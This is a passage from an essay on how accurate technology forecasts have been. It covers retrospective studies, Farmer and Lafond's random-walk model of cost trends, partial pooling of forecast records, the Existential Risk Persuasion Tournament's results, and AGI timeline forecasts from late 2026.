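Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as correct if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What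 It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that an extension of the project to 1,055 forecasts also found that forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate.

Open Philanthropy then funded a follow-up on long-range forecasts, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). Mullins found that accuracy did not fall as forecasts reached further ahead: 34% were correct at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The scoring rule may hide a decline, because a forecast counts as correct within a six-year window at a ten-year horizon but an 18-year window at a thirty-year horizon. Accuracy varied by subject, from 18% for the economy to 41% for population, with technology at 37%. Mullins also scored 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book and judged 12 of them (38%) correct.

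Kott and Perconti (2018) found much higher figures in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. The two US Army Research Laboratory researchers took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten experts graded the forecasts, with partial credit for those that were partly true, and the average grade was 0.76. The share counted as correct is 81% if a forecast has to be at least half true, and 73% if it has to be more than half true. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% pointed to a promising direction of research.

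Kott and Perconti's 76% is higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found at long range partly because the two studies define success differently. Suppose somebody predicted in 1991 that an army would have a certain drone in 2020, and it appeared in 1999. Kott and Perconti would count that as correct because the drone existed by 2020. Under the 30% rule it would be wrong because the drone didn't appear between about 2011 and 2029.

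Kott and Perconti's overall figure combines groups of forecasts whose average grades differ as much as Albright's. The average grade was 0.95 for sensors and 0.94 for cyber and electronic warfare, but only 0.50 for weapons aimed at visible targets. That last group has nine forecasts, and four of them form two pairs in which one author expected lasers or electromagnetic guns and another said there wouldn't be any. The two forecasts in such a pair can't both be right, so the 0.50 partly measures how much the authors disagreed.

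The sources made 95 statements, but Kott and Perconti merged similar ones. Counting every statement separately could change the 81% to anything from 69% to 84%, depending on whether the repeated forecasts were mostly wrong or mostly right.

We can run a rough version of the test on real data with two of these studies. We use the rates from Albright's results to predict Kott and Perconti's, counting a forecast as correct if it was at least half true. By that measure, 36 of their 38 forecasts about information technologies and 30 of their 43 about physical ones were correct. Albright reports only "below about 50%" for the other fields, so the 40% we use for them is a guess.

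| Rates we use | Information | Physical | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all technology | 45% | 45% | 0.28 |
| Separate rates | 80% | 40% | 0.19 |
| No record at all | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Separate rates for information and physical technologies clearly predict better than a single rate, which does worse than having no record. Albright's results correctly predict that forecasts about information are more accurate, but they put both rates too low. The test also slightly favors separate rates, since Kott and Perconti seem to have drawn the line between information and physical technologies after they saw the grades.

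Dividing forecasts by expertise is less useful. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of American predictions from that period had come true or were on the way, and that experts did barely better than anyone else. All these studies start from what people predicted, so they leave out technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the studies' most serious limitation. It matters a great deal when using the record to judge how often technology takes us by surprise.

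### Cost trends in 53 technologies

Prices avoid most of the trouble with vague forecasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the costs of 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and tested how well a simple rule would have predicted them. They modelled each cost as a *random walk with drift*:

log of next year's cost = log of this year's cost + drift + a random shock.

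The drift is the average yearly change, which for solar panels is about −0.10, or a fall of about 10% a year. The shocks add up over time. If a shortage raises the price of panels, the model's new forecast starts from the higher price and doesn't return to the old trend line.

The model also predicts the size of its own errors. If *volatility* means the typical size of a yearly shock, the average squared error, measured in units of volatility squared, should be

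(m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m).

- m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster uses.
- τ (tau) is the number of years ahead.

In the second pair of brackets, τ comes from future shocks, and τ² ÷ m comes from uncertainty about the drift. With five past changes and a forecast ten years ahead, the result is 2 × (10 + 20) = 60, so a typical error is √60, or almost eight times an ordinary yearly shock. With 16 past changes, the typical error falls to about four times an ordinary yearly shock.

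Farmer and Lafond tested this by *hindcasting*. From each past year, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, using only the five latest changes at that point. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what had happened.

Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift and volatility separately for each technology, since transistors got cheaper far faster than milk. The squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model predicted, because shocks tend to persist and a good year often follows another. Most of the records were too short to estimate this persistence for each technology, so they used a single value, 0.63, for all of them. With that value, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly every horizon, but were slightly too small at one and two years.

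That match is less impressive than it sounds, because they picked 0.63 to make the errors fit. When they averaged the estimates for individual technologies instead, they got 0.25, which fitted poorly. Still, one number had to fit the errors at 20 horizons, and there might not have been one that did. A more serious problem is that they first dropped 13 of the 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because their costs showed no clear improvement over the whole record. A forecaster in 1975 couldn't have known which ones to drop. The good fit therefore applies to technologies that did keep improving, which is survivorship bias again.

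In the solar forecast, the shared number learned from other technologies makes a forecaster less certain. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Continuing the drift gives a price of about $0.15 in 2030, with a two-thirds chance that it falls between $0.05 and $0.42. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The same formula would give about 1% if shocks didn't persist.

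A cost forecaster also has to decide what to treat as a trial. Moore's law, in its general form, says that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, whereas Wright's law ties the fall to the total produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws' forecast errors mostly have the same sign and a similar size. The choice between years and production matters much less here than the choice between years and computing did in Davidson's forecast of AGI. This is likely because, when production grows at a steady rate, the total grows by about the same percentage each year, so the two laws predict nearly the same costs.

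### Partial pooling

Farmer and Lafond used a separate drift for each technology but the same persistence value for all of them. Statisticians can also partly share a single parameter across groups, which they call *partial pooling*. Each group's estimate then lies between its own rate and the rate for all groups combined, and it is closer to its own rate when the group has more cases.

For example, 35% of all the forecasts in the documents that Mullins scored were correct. We can add 20 imaginary forecasts to each document, 7 of them correct, just as Laplace's rule adds imaginary trials.

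| Document | Correct | Its own rate | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agriculture 2000* (1983) | 7 of 7 | 100% | 52% |
| NASA's *Outlook for Space* | 19 of 28 | 68% | 54% |
| Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) | 12 of 32 | 38% | 37% |
| Gordon and Helmer's forecasting study (1964) | 11 of 61 | 18% | 22% |
| *Global Trends 2015* (2000) | 0 of 1 | 0% | 33% |

Almost everyone would accept that the next forecast in *Agriculture 2000* could be wrong, and that *Global Trends 2015* could still have value after one failure. Partial pooling reflects this by moving the estimates for both a long way towards the average. It moves the estimate for the 1964 study only slightly, because 61 forecasts are a fair amount of evidence.

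The 20 imaginary cases are only an illustration. The number should depend on how much the groups differ beyond what chance would produce. We should add few imaginary cases if the groups differ a lot and many if they hardly differ, which comes close to treating all the groups as one. Choosing this number is equivalent to choosing the correlation ρ between inventions in one field, and 20 imaginary cases correspond to a ρ of 1/21, or about 0.05.

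We can sometimes avoid choosing between a coarse and a fine unit of analysis by including both fields and inventions in one model and estimating from the record how much the fields differ. This works well when there are many fields and plenty of outcomes. We can't estimate how much fields vary when there are only two or three of them, or when the record contains no catastrophes, however many fields it covers.

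Pooling also needs a shared measure. Farmer and Lafond used unit cost because it is comparable across technologies, but even that comparison is imperfect, since a television in 1970 was a much better product than one in 1950. There is no similar measure of danger for thalidomide, airships and AI. We could count deaths, but we would have to assume that we could learn something about the chance of killing everyone from the chance of killing thousands. We would also still have to decide which technologies to pool with AI, which is the reference class problem again.

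### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants: experts on particular risks, and *superforecasters*, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organizers wanted to see whether people who disagreed could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-term questions is associated with any particular view of the long run.

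According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, and debate hardly brought them closer. Base rates probably explain much of this gap, since the best tournament forecasters usually start from them. Humans have never gone extinct, and most technologies have spread slowly, so a forecaster who starts from those facts needs a lot of evidence to reach 3%. The two groups' odds differ by a factor of about eight, much less than the factor of fifty between counting AI as a new field and counting it as one new invention.

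By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the two groups did on AI:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
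| The actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. But all four results came from rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

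The experts' advantage on AI didn't extend to climate technology, where both groups expected faster progress than occurred and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In these cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

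Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than they would have by assuming no change or extending the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A forecaster who assumed slow change everywhere would therefore have scored well overall while missing what happened in AI. As with Kahn and Wiener's list, average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in any one field.

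### Davidson's forecast in late 2026

Davidson's 2021 report is a purer test of slow base rates because he deliberately ignored what AI could do. The forecasts from late 2026 are very different.

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | AGI | End of 2036 | 8% |
| Davidson, 2021, supposing no AGI by 2025 | AGI | End of 2036 | 4.6% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
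| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | Over 50%, provisionally 65% |

The third row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update also predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The last row comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg is a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

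The three milestones differ. Davidson meant AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human, which is close to the AI Futures Project's milestone. Legg's "minimal AGI" is easier to reach because it only has to match an ordinary person. Davidson's 4.6% works out to roughly 0.4% a year. Moving from that to the AI Futures Project's 35% for little more than a year would require evidence that multiplies the odds by more than 100, and moving to its 65% would require evidence that multiplies them by more than 400.

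We shouldn't grade one forecast by another, and recent forecasts change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that makes human programmers dispensable from late 2029 to mid-2028. But we do have some results to test forecasts against. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) reports that in that month the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem in analysis that had been open since 1991. In 2022 the superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at a contest for high-school students by 2025.

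If AGI arrives by 2036, we will be able to score Davidson's definitions of a trial. His central forecast was 4% when he counted years, 8% for research and 15% for computing, so the Brier scores would be 0.92, 0.85 and 0.72. All three scores are bad, but the forecasts would score better the more closely their trials followed the growth of the field. A base rate per year works only if each year contains roughly the same amount of work, which was not true of AI.

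This shows that a forecast made without looking at AI's abilities deserves little weight once we can see them. Davidson's calculation could still have been right, since events with an 8% chance do happen. This also isn't a reason to stop using slow reference classes. People who gave them up for every exciting technology would have done badly on hydrogen and carbon capture, and AI gets so much attention partly because it has moved so fast.

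The tournament is even less useful for judging extinction risk. The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the short questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so we can't settle the argument by deferring to the most accurate forecasters. The superforecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, which is a reason to distrust their dates but weaker evidence about whether capable AI will kill people. Faster progress does, however, leave less time to make AI safe. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

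Waiting won't settle the extinction forecasts in the same way. If humanity reaches 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% will have a Brier score of 0.00001 and the experts' 3% a score of 0.0009, a tiny difference. We would need about 112 separate civilizations that built AI and survived the century before the record favoured 0.38% over 3% by 20 to 1.
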